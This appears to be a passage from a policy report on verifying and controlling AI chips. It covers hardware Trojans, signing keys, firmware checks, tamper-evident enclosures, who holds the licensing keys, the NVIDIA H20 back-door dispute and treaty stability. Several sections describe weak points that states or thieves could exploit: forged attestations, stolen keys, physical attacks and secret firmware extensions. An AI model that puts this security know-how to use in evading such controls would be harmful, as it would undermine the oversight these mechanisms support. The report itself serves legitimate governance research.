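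A flaw in one protection can undo the others. Even a perfect enclosure, for example, does not remove a back door that was already in the chip when it was sealed. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that the threats change over a chip's life. Hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious circuits, are mainly a danger during design and manufacturing, while attempts to learn secrets by measuring a chip from outside are mainly a danger once it is in use. Guarding a data centre well therefore addresses only some of the threats.

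### Why confidence in AI chips is low

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, list six challenges to confidence in the security features of AI chips, one of which is a mixed track record. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly bypassed leading companies' hardware protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some products have improved. Bypassing Apple's restrictions on an iPhone was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update.

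A count of known flaws is hard to interpret because researchers find more flaws in products they study closely. That makes the second challenge, poor security practice, more worrying. Hardware companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products. Intel's own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities that the company reported discovering in 2024. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that NVIDIA had no standing programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. At the time, NVIDIA's GPUs also lacked a hardware security module, a part of the chip that handles only security and is therefore simpler to protect, and instead used a processor with broader duties.

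Better habits wouldn't remove the other four challenges:

- Security can cost speed or delay a product, and customers pay for speed.
- The verifier may distrust the companies that designed and made the chip, especially if the United States and China are checking each other.
- The chips may sit in a building that an untrusted party controls.
- Nobody can usually repair a flaw in finished circuits. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

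Baker and colleagues conclude that the security features in the AI chips of 2025 and the following generation are unlikely to be robust. They allow that existing features might be secure enough, but a verifier would need evidence of that.

### Comparing a chip with its design

AI chip designs are trade secrets, so someone has to persuade the designer to disclose at least the parts that matter for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping these parts in dedicated blocks that the designer can publish for outside audit. According to Ansari, the FlexHEG proposal recommends starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust.

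Publishing a good block does not show that the chip uses it. Baker and colleagues warn that the block could be a decoy, so the verifier also has to check that it controls the functions it is supposed to. Petrie and Aarne write that spreading security functions throughout a chip makes them harder to disable but also harder to audit. Embedded off-switches have this drawback, because an auditor would have to confirm that each of thousands of blocks is connected properly.

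The next task is to check that the manufactured chip matches its design. Factories already test chips extensively, but mainly to find defects and confirm that the intended functions work, so a chip could pass every test and still contain an extra function that nobody thought to test for.

A laboratory can look for additions to a chip by stripping it layer by layer, scanning each layer with an electron microscope, and comparing the images with the chip's layout, which maps its wires and transistors. Chip companies already do this to investigate failures and settle intellectual property disputes.

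Verifying a chip also requires comparing its scanned layout with the original design. Engineers write that design in a hardware description language, which resembles computer code, and software converts it into a list of connected components and then into a layout. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an open research problem. Repeating the conversion may not show whether the layout is faithful to the design, because the software can produce a different layout each time. It also takes a lot of computing power, since work on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Even if the layout matches, someone still has to review the original description for back doors.

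Scanning destroys the chip, so the verifier can examine only a sample. If 1% of a large batch had been altered, a sample of 300 would give a 95% chance of catching the alteration and would cost $9 million at $30,000 a chip. If only 0.1% had been altered, the same chance would require about 3,000 chips, at a cost of about $90 million. An alteration to the master design would be in every chip, so even one chip would contain it, but the difficulty would be recognising it in the images.

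Modern chips can have as many as 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across, so a full scan is also slow. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies to different depths and scanning them at once. That should detect an alteration that every copy shares, but it would be much less reliable for one in only a few chips, because the laboratory would examine just one layer of each. Scanning only the security module would save time, but then the verifier would need another reason to trust the rest of the chip.

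These costs favour putting the checks in a small separate chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the FlexHEG series, proposes close oversight of the factories that would make these guarantee processors, so that a back door would have to get past several safeguards. Manufacturing machines could be locked to one design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise any change. Cameras would monitor production, laboratories would image finished chips in detail, and security researchers would receive randomly chosen devices to attack.

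Factory staff also offer some protection. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that a change to an existing design normally needs several layers of approval and that many people would know about it. Such checks would protect better against a single corrupt employee than against a government that can give orders to the whole company.

Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique is enough, so they recommend combining several and focusing the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They also propose neutral verification authorities, because chip companies are secretive and rival states won't trust each other's claims.

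The US government has begun to define levels of this kind for its own use. According to Rambus, which sells chip security technology, the National Security Agency (NSA) released two reports in August 2026 on deliberate threats to custom chips during design and manufacturing. One describes the practices needed for Level of Assurance 1, the first of three planned levels. An American buyer could reasonably ask a supplier to meet a level like this. China would probably want a different assessor, because the NSA developed the Clipper chip.

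### Keys and firmware

Even if a chip is built correctly, someone with a copy of its signing key can forge evidence that appears to come from it. Ordinary buyers rely on the manufacturer to create the keys and keep no copies. A verifier that distrusts the manufacturer needs to observe or control that process. The verifier also needs to prevent the chip's designer from abusing its power to sign firmware updates.

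Baker and colleagues propose revoking a stolen key, which means declaring it invalid so that nobody accepts its signatures. This limits the damage once someone discovers the theft, but until then, reports signed with the key look genuine.

Firmware checks are also partly circular, because the reference value usually comes from the company that wrote the firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier work out the value together by simulating an approved startup in a protected environment. This would remove the need to accept the company's figure, but both sides would have to trust the simulation environment.

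The code that runs first is the hardest to check, because no earlier code can check it. Malicious startup code might hide itself from the measurement, so Baker and colleagues think the verifier may have to examine the memory holding this code under a microscope. Manufacturers often make the code permanent so that owners can't change it, but then nobody can correct a mistake in it either.

The software above the firmware looks like an even larger problem. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and people found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it within a few years. But a system built only for verification could leave out most of what Linux does. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert told Baker and colleagues that a hypervisor like this would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.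 It might also be possible to formally verify a program that small, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. The proof would still assume that the hardware behaves as described.

### People with physical access

Trusted execution environments have failed against people with physical access to the machine, and their makers don't promise protection from every such attack. NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the GPUs are meant to withstand. Ansari reports that confidential computing systems in general treat such attacks as out of scope, and quotes a RAND report finding that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

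Those exclusions make sense for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, which has guards and a reputation to protect. Under a treaty, however, the verifier suspects the party with physical access.

A sealed enclosure is supposed to fill this gap, but Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things researchers still have to design and manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against physical attacks by well-resourced groups, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

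The remaining research task is red-teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat a system so that its designers can fix it. Baker and colleagues suggest developing and piloting the technology first, then bringing in world-class attackers, perhaps through an international contest or intelligence agencies, and only then manufacturing it in volume, because a flaw that is easy to fix in a prototype could be permanent in a million chips. Intelligence agencies have the right skills, but an agency that found a flaw in a rival's safeguards might prefer not to disclose it. A verifier should therefore want some testers who are free to publish.

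Publishing a detailed design helps attackers as well as reviewers. Baker and colleagues think the best approach may be to publish some measures and keep others secret. Secrecy is harder for devices installed in another country's data centre, whose owner will want to know exactly what is inside them.

### Evidence of tampering and nuclear safeguards

A determined state could probably break into any enclosure eventually, so Ansari would settle for tamper-evident hardware, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Besides using seals, the agency's inspectors keep accounts of declared nuclear material, visit sites, use remote cameras, take environmental samples and study satellite images. The equivalents for chips might include a register of every chip, on-site inspections, and laboratory examination of randomly chosen chips. To tamper with its hardware undetected, a state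 would have to evade all of these checks.

A broken seal is useful only if an inspector sees it in time. A cluster of 10,000 chips like those in the accounting example, at 40% utilisation, needs about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors came once a year, the owner could break the seals just after a visit and finish a run of that size about eleven months before the next inspection. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need less than three days, so even weekly visits could be too infrequent.

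Cameras could shorten the delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that the atomic energy agency increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its inspections. The draft would combine tamper-proof cameras with inspectors and functions on the chips. Cameras and their recordings also need protection, but a camera is a much simpler device than an AI accelerator.

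Someone also has to be able to act on the evidence. Under the draft treaty, if verification could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to power the chips off, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off. This works while the state admits inspectors. If it expelled them, other governments would know something was wrong, but the chips would keep running. Those governments could respond with sanctions or other pressure, or rely on enclosures that disable the chips when opened, which would again require strong physical protection.

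The nuclear comparison is weaker in other ways too. Ansari notes that radioactive material can be detected at a border, but chips give off no such signal. The atomic energy agency works with the consent of its member states, cannot disable a facility on its own, and had decades to develop. Ansari also cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample hardware. Its designers judged that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

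### The verifier's own equipment

The verifier's sensors and computers also need checking. The owner will inspect them for spying devices, but the verifier has to make sure the owner hasn't tampered with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier buy its equipment from suppliers it trusts, put it in tamper-evident enclosures and regularly inspect a random sample. The verifier could also run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers, since a device with a back door is unlikely to give the same false answer as the others.

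Rerunning the owner's work is harder, because the verifier would naturally use the same type of chip as the owner. If that type has a back door, the verifier's copy might have it too. The verifier could instead imitate the chip on trusted hardware, but one interviewee estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation. On comparable hardware, imitating one second of work would take nearly three hours, so this is practical only for tiny samples.

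*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is fairly optimistic about building equipment that both sides can accept. One scheme it describes needs special-purpose verification devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Neither requirement depends on the security of the owner's AI chips. The report says that, with a serious effort, it could be possible to verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years.

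Other researchers try to design systems that don't require the parties to trust the same chip. Cankaya and colleagues took this approach with their gateway partly because Ilhan and colleagues had found no single technique that gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a similar position. The system it describes could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and would not need a chip that both sides trust. Seals and signing keys could help, but would never be the only defence against counterfeits or tampering.

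Both designs require guards and inspectors to check the building instead of the chip, making sure that the devices are wired correctly and that no other connection exists. People know much more about searching a building for cables than about searching a chip for a hidden circuit, so this is probably a good trade-off where the owner allows it. Neither design helps with a chip whose location is unknown.

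### Cryptography that can't be updated

Attestation reports, firmware updates and operating licences all depend on digital signatures. If mathematicians find a weakness in a signature method, a website can switch to another by updating its software, but a chip may not be able to. Designers may build the signature check into permanent circuits or startup code so that the owner cannot tamper with it, but then nobody can replace it either. According to Ansari, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, acknowledges that hardware has to be replaced if a method built into it becomes obsolete.

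Embedded off-switches would use security blocks that are all built for one signature method, ECDSA. If ECDSA were broken, every block on every chip would be vulnerable, and no update could fix it. A licence check in firmware is easier to change, but the chip would use the old signature method to check the update that introduces the new one. The maker would therefore have to deliver the update before anyone can forge the old signatures.

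This stopped being a distant concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

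The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so the weaknesses' effect on chip signatures is unknown. If they let someone forge the signatures a chip accepts, false attestation reports, altered firmware and fake licences could all pass as genuine. If they concern another kind of cryptography, chips might be unaffected. Until more is public, nobody outside the group that knows the details can tell which chips, if any, need replacing.

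Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. How quickly a chip can move depends on how much of its cryptography the maker can still change. A government about to require new security functions in hardware has good reason to settle this first, because a method that looks safe when the design is finished must stay safe for as long as the chips are in use.

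### What to ask for

A company buying chips for its own use may need only the maker's list of exclusions and plan for replacing old cryptography. A regulator should also want independent tests, since the company it regulates may own the machines. A rival state would need evidence for every item below, from sources not controlled by the country that made the chips.

| Link | Evidence to ask for | Source |
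|---|---|---|
| Design | The original description of the security functions, and evidence that they control the rest of the chip | Baker and colleagues |
| Manufacture | Images of randomly chosen chips, compared with the design, and records of who oversaw production | *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* |
| Independent assurance | The level of checking this type of chip received, and the neutral body that did it | Ilhan and colleagues |
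| Keys | How the maker created the keys, who could have copied them, and how to revoke them | Baker and colleagues |
| Firmware | Reference values that do not come from the maker alone, and an examination of the permanent startup code | Baker and colleagues |
| Physical access | A written list of the attacks that the product does not protect against | Ansari |
| Enclosure | Results of outside attempts to defeat it, with the testers' skills and resources stated | O'Gara and colleagues |
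| Response to tampering | How soon inspectors would notice, and what would happen to the chips if assurance failed | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| Verifier's equipment | Inspections of sample devices, or a design in which neither side has to trust the other's chips | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Cryptography | Which methods are permanent, and a date for moving the rest to post-quantum standards | Anthropic |

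## Deciding who may grant and withdraw permission

A chip that needs licences or rule updates keeps working only while it receives files with valid signatures. It can't check why a file was signed, so it accepts a licence that an official signed under threat, or that a thief signed with a stolen key, just as it accepts one signed after a careful inspection. Whoever holds the private signing key therefore decides which chips run, even if a law or treaty gives that decision to someone else.

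The key-holder can refuse permission by doing nothing, because these chips stop when their allowance runs out. A cyberattack that closes the licensing office therefore has the same effect on the owner as a hostile decision to withhold permission.

Whoever controls one key can also sometimes override whoever controls another. In Petrie's licensing design, the public key that checks licences is part of the chip's firmware, so the company that signs firmware could release a version with a different key or with no check at all. If a treaty gave two governments joint control of licences but left firmware signing with the manufacturer, the manufacturer could override them, and so could any government able to give it orders. The permanent public key in embedded off-switches avoids this, but nobody could replace it if the matching private key were stolen.

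### Who could hold the keys

For licences, as for FlexHEG's updates, the key-holder could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

The chip's maker is the simplest choice to hold the key because it already signs the firmware. But it has to obey the law of its home country, so foreign buyers would depend on that country's government too. Giving the key to the exporting state would make this dependence explicit.

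*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes licences issued by the government of the country where the chip is supposed to operate. This would remove the foreign leverage, but it would give the host government much more power over its own companies and citizens. Other countries would also have to trust it not to license a secret project of its own. An owner who holds the key doesn't depend on any of these governments and can make stolen chips useless, but can't assure anyone else that the chips will block forbidden work.

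| Key-holder | Whom it protects | Whom it exposes | If the key-holder is unreachable | If the key-holder is coerced or hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's maker | The maker and, indirectly, its home state | Every buyer | Chips stop worldwide as their licences run out | It can stop foreign chips on its government's orders, or charge for renewals |
| Exporting state | Itself, against smuggling and misuse abroad | Importing states and their companies | Exported chips stop, including those of honest buyers | It can use renewals as leverage in unrelated disputes |
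| Host state | Itself, against a foreign shutdown | Local owners, and other countries that rely on the rule | Chips in that country stop | It can stop a critic's chips or license its own breaches |
| Owner | Itself, including against theft | Everyone who relies on the rule | Only the owner's chips stop | It can license any work it likes |
| Several parties | Each party against the others | Owners and states outside the group | Depends on how many signatures a licence needs | One party may be able to block or approve everything, or may need allies |

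### How many signatures to require

In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n key-holders can approve something together, so it takes n − k + 1 of them to block it. (The FlexHEG report gives the number as n − k, but the remaining k could then still approve.)

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favors requiring a small set of major states or blocs to all sign any change to the rules. Each could veto a change, so none could use an update against a rival. Smaller states could share one vote as a bloc. The drawback is that the group can't act on a risk until the member least worried about it agrees. A supermajority would be quicker, but it could single out one country, for instance by slowing a type of chip used mainly in that country.

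If a licence required every member's signature, any member could stop any chip by withholding its own. The report therefore suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. Disabling a chip would then require all of them to agree, which would protect owners from a single hostile government but would also let a single friendly government keep a violator's chips running.

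The number of signatures required affects reliability too. Suppose there are five key-holders and each is unreachable for 1% of renewals, independently of the others. If all five must sign, about 4.9% of renewals fail. If any three are enough, about one in 100,000 fails, but a thief can then forge a licence with three stolen keys instead of five.

### A cluster in one country with another country's chips

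Suppose a company in country A runs 10,000 chips that a company in country B designed. The two governments have agreed that no training run may exceed 10^25 FLOP, and each licence lasts a week.

If B alone signs the licences, it can enforce the limit. It can also stop the cluster during a dispute about tariffs, and A would have only diplomatic remedies. A two-week outage at B's licensing office would stop the cluster as well.

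If only A signs licences, B can't shut anything down, but B has to trust A to refuse licences to A's own projects. With chips like those in the accounting example, a forbidden run would take about 29 days, so A would have to renew each chip's licence four times. B could not stop the run even if its inspectors noticed it.

Requiring both signatures would still let B stop the cluster by refusing to sign, just as if it held the only key. A's signature would protect A only against B licensing chips that A wanted stopped. Accepting either signature would let A license itself, which it could also do if it were the sole key holder. One party is therefore always exposed when two parties share a single kind of permission.

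Adding a third country and accepting any two of the three signatures would break the tie. Without the third country's agreement, B could not stop the cluster and A could not keep a forbidden run going. But the third country would then become the target for bribes or threats.

Another solution, from FlexHEG, is to separate changing the rules from keeping the chips running. In the basic scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a new firmware version needs every approver's signature, but fewer approvers can extend the current version before it expires. If one signature were enough for an extension, A could keep its cluster running even if B were unreachable or hostile, but could not raise the limit they had both signed without B's signature.

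This suits this case better than any arrangement of licences, although it requires chips that can enforce the limit themselves. Extensions also make cheating possible. If A and B later agreed on a lower limit, A might secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips could attest to the version they were running, but A could claim that some had been lost. To prevent conflicting approvals, the report suggests keeping each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs. It leaves the details to further research.

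A might also suspect that B's company had hidden a weakness in the guarantee processors. One proposed remedy is to pass everything through two processors, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. A weakness in one processor could then not let forbidden work through, but it could probably still stop permitted work, because either processor could cause a mismatch.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

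These suspicions became public on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less advanced AI chip designed for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". It also asked for supporting evidence, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

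The regulator drew its stated grounds from the American debate. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. It did not cite any flaw found by testing an H20. Proposing a control had apparently been enough to cast doubt on chips already on sale.

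NVIDIA denied the allegation and in August published a fuller response, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and calls such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the user controls, such as performance monitoring, but rejects permanent controls in hardware.

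NVIDIA's denial can't reassure a buyer who distrusts the company, because the buyer can't see inside the chip. NVIDIA's distinction is also harder to maintain now that its Fleet Intelligence software is no longer optional for foreign cloud companies.

The dispute may have cost NVIDIA sales. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. It's hard to say how much fear of back doors contributed, because Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry. The think tank CSIS says Beijing had used earlier US export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads.

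### What governments said in 2026

In 2026 Chinese officials objected to new US measures mainly as interference in trade. In July, after reports that the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act, Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The remarks Chow quotes don't mention back doors.

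In November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised the new US rule on remote access to chips, calling such practices economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the enforcement of one country's laws in another (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). This complaint would apply even more strongly to operating licences signed by US officials, because a decision in Washington could then stop machines inside an importing country's data centres.

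Malaysia, one of the countries the November rule treats as a high risk for diversion, has been more cooperative. It also has a lot at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in November that operators should follow the rule. He also asked Washington to clarify the rule's licensing requirements and how it applies to data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

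By December the minister was complaining about enforcement. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities were struggling because they lacked proper records of chip customers, so Malaysia asked the United States for the importers' names. A host state in this position could hardly run a licensing scheme, since it would not know which companies had chips. It would first need its own register or access to the exporter's.

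### Objections to built-in controls

Some critics fear surveillance. CSIS warns that attackers could exploit chips that "call home", and Tech Policy Press worries that a tracking system could reveal sensitive locations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that timed location checks do not reveal which models a chip is training or what data it is processing. Companies would hold the location data, and the owner would control the software.

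This is a good answer for location checks, but FlexHEG needs a different one because its guarantee processor can access everything that enters and leaves the chip. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, owners would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. But an owner might not feel free to refuse if the regulator treated refusal as evidence of guilt.

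NVIDIA's main security objection, that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, applies most strongly to licences. If millions of chips relied on one signing key, an attacker who destroyed it could stop them all. Requiring any three of five signatures would greatly reduce this risk. A location check adds software and servers to defend, but an attack on them would stop the chips only if the chips had to pass the check to keep working.

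Publishing the designs would help outsiders find weaknesses, and Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG to be fully open source, but this may not satisfy a suspicious government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two published encryption standards. The paper suggests that rival states design sensitive parts together and justify each choice to one another, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce.

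Governments could also abuse controls for political ends. The report proposes limiting enforcement functions to specialised AI chips and keeping them out of personal devices. It also proposes a baseline ruleset, which it compares to a bill of rights, that would always allow small-scale computing even if the current rules expired. Such a ruleset would be very difficult to build into early versions. A simpler protection is to choose controls that leave less room for discretion. If chips lock when they are too far from an approved landmark, the landmark's operator can control where chips work but can't single out one owner's chips from others in the same place.

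The commercial objection is that buyers will go elsewhere. CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to market themselves as neutral alternatives. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly over US control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also played a part, so the example can't show how many sales a chip control would lose.

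Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raises the possibility that controls would benefit the Chinese company Huawei, although its chips were then far behind American ones in quality and scale. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the alternative to checking where chips go is broader export restrictions, which also push buyers towards rivals. Neither side offers an estimate comparing the two losses. A country that bought from Huawei to escape American control might end up depending on China instead.

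### The Clipper chip

Both sides of this argument cite the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Its back door relied on key escrow, a system that stored copies of the encryption keys. NVIDIA says researchers found fundamental flaws in the system. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies promoted the privacy of their alternatives to win customers, while American companies lost business and their reputations suffered. The government eventually abandoned the chip.

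The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks differ from the Clipper programme because they need no new hardware and can't read anyone's data. Clipper was also classified and used secret algorithms, whereas companies would run the location checks themselves and the government would send Congress unclassified reports. These differences make Clipper a poor comparison for the Chip Security Act.

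The comparison with Clipper fits operating licences much better. A licence would not expose private messages, but a government would again hold a key to hardware that other people had bought. Like Clipper, FlexHEG would have access to private data and, at least in its most secure form, need special hardware. Its open design and shared approval would avoid Clipper's secrecy and dependence on one government, but only if states adopted both.

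### Commitments between rival states

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, states use the chips to prove that they are following the rules. If one stops providing proof, the others can retaliate or stop complying too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules, so no state can abandon them overnight.

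The report uses a simple model to ask whether two rivals would keep such an agreement. Each values keeping it at 1 and losing the race at 0, the same as a catastrophe. Breaking the agreement restarts the race and pays only if:

W × (1 − D) × p > 1

Here W is the value of winning the race, D is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the probability that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. With W at 1.5 and D at 10%, a state would gain from breaking the agreement only if p were above about 74%. Fast detection would keep p closer to 50%, because the other side could respond before it fell far behind.

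The result depends heavily on W, as the report acknowledges. If D stays at 10% and W is above about 2.2, a state does better by breaking the agreement even when p is only 50%. The report estimates that W could be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. Under this model, cooperation is therefore plausible for cautious states but not for very ambitious ones.

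The report concludes that verification alone would probably be more stable than a binding ruleset. If one state secretly found a way round the ruleset, it could refuse to sign any update that fixed the weakness. That state could then build a large lead while everyone else's chips remained restricted. Under a verification-based agreement, the others could respond as soon as they detected the breach.

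Another option is a mutual veto, which would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing power. The aim would be to give a state falling behind enough leverage to negotiate a slower pace or a share of the technology. But it would also let a few officials stop much of another bloc's AI industry.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power. They urge caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. FlexHEG is one such tool, because its firmware determines whether the guarantee processor only reports on the chip's work or can also block it. A state that accepted the device for verification might later receive an update that let others restrict its chips. To prevent this, it could insist on a veto over firmware updates, or agree only to equipment such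 as power meters, which cannot stop a chip.

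## Introducing the controls: existing chips, cost and time

Another advantage of power meters is that they work with the chips data centres already own. Most of the stronger controls need new firmware, extra equipment or a new chip, and even a perfect design would do little until a large share of the world's AI hardware contains it. How long that takes depends mainly on whether existing chips can be adapted or have to be replaced.

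### Adapting existing chips

A firmware update is the quickest way to introduce the controls. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small processors on each GPU, and some of them run a management component with access to everything in the GPU, including its memory. New firmware for that component could check licences or record what the chip runs, without new parts. CNAS suggested starting with exported chips, by linking an early form of operating licence to the terms of the export licence.

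The manufacturer has to cooperate because the chips accept only firmware that it has signed. The owners also have to cooperate, because chips now in use run without anyone's permission and would keep working if an owner ignored the update. Cloud companies that want to keep buying from NVIDIA would probably install it, but buyers of smuggled chips would not.

A device attached to an existing server could be more secure, because its designers could build it for that purpose. Petrie and Aarne consider several places to put it. The server's management module plugs in and is easy to swap, but the AI chip's data doesn't pass through it, so its readings are less trustworthy. A device in a spare expansion slot might read the chip's memory directly, although NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked such access when they wrote in 2025. The network card is promising, and Amazon is already fitting its own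 cards to its NVL72 racks.

The device could be much slower than the AI chip. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main processing units, so a device with about 0.5% of the chip's computing power could recheck the work of one unit.

Adding a secure enclosure is harder. Petrie and Aarne found only four products, from two companies, with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. Someone would have to adapt that technology to the shape and heat of AI servers. Tamper-evident seals and cameras would be much simpler, and data centres usually have cameras already.

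### Building controls into new chips

Embedded off-switches and the most secure version of FlexHEG need new chips. The manufacturer would have to do much of the work and repeat it for each type of chip.

Several manufacturers would have to take part. Epoch AI tracks chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. A mechanism that only NVIDIA adopted would not cover Google's chips, for example. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s.

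Petrie and Aarne mention high-bandwidth memory as a way to reach several chip designers at once, because all leading AI chips use it and only three companies make it. Future versions may contain small processors that could check the chip's work, but today's memory has little or no such ability.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale, adapted from the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use:

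- **Currently deployable** (levels 7 to 9): a working prototype or product exists.
- **Near-term** (levels 4 to 6): the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D** (levels 2 and 3): the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative** (level 1): nobody has a clear plan for building it.

Six mechanisms appear at two levels because their simpler versions are further along, so Ansari's summary has 26 entries.

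| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 4 | 1 | 3 | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4 | 1 | 2 | Software location checks, customer identity checks |
| Requires R&D | 1 | 4 | 3 | Computation meters on the chip, proof of training, off-switches |
| Speculative | 0 | 1 | 2 | Training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically |

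Ansari then asks which mechanisms suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a treaty with many members, and voluntary action by companies. Domestic regulators can do a lot with billing records, identity checks and account suspensions. For a treaty, Ansari names six core mechanisms: computation meters on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspections and controls on the chip supply chain. The first four still require R&D.

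This supports Ansari's finding that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. The other two core mechanisms are exceptions, since inspections are possible now and supply-chain controls are partly in force. If its members accepted inspectors, a treaty could therefore start before the chips were ready.

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, without an expert panel or independent review. Some mechanisms could be readier than the table indicates, because Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, and chip companies and intelligence agencies may have made progress they haven't published.

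Some of the evidence has also changed since April. Ansari rated attestation of AI workloads as requiring R&D largely because confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, but NVIDIA now supports it on eight-GPU systems and whole racks. Researchers have begun testing workload classifiers on disguised training, which Ansari had listed as a gap. The ratings for off-switches and FlexHEG seem more reliable because they rest on the lack of a working prototype.

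### Development and replacement times

Ansari writes that the least mature mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and a further 4 years to deploy widely, and credits both figures to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*. The summary of that report, from January 2024, includes the first figure as an estimate of how long leading chip companies would need to make the security features tamper-evident or tamper-proof, if they worked on it seriously. The summary has no figure for deployment, so the second figure depends on Ansari's account of the full report.

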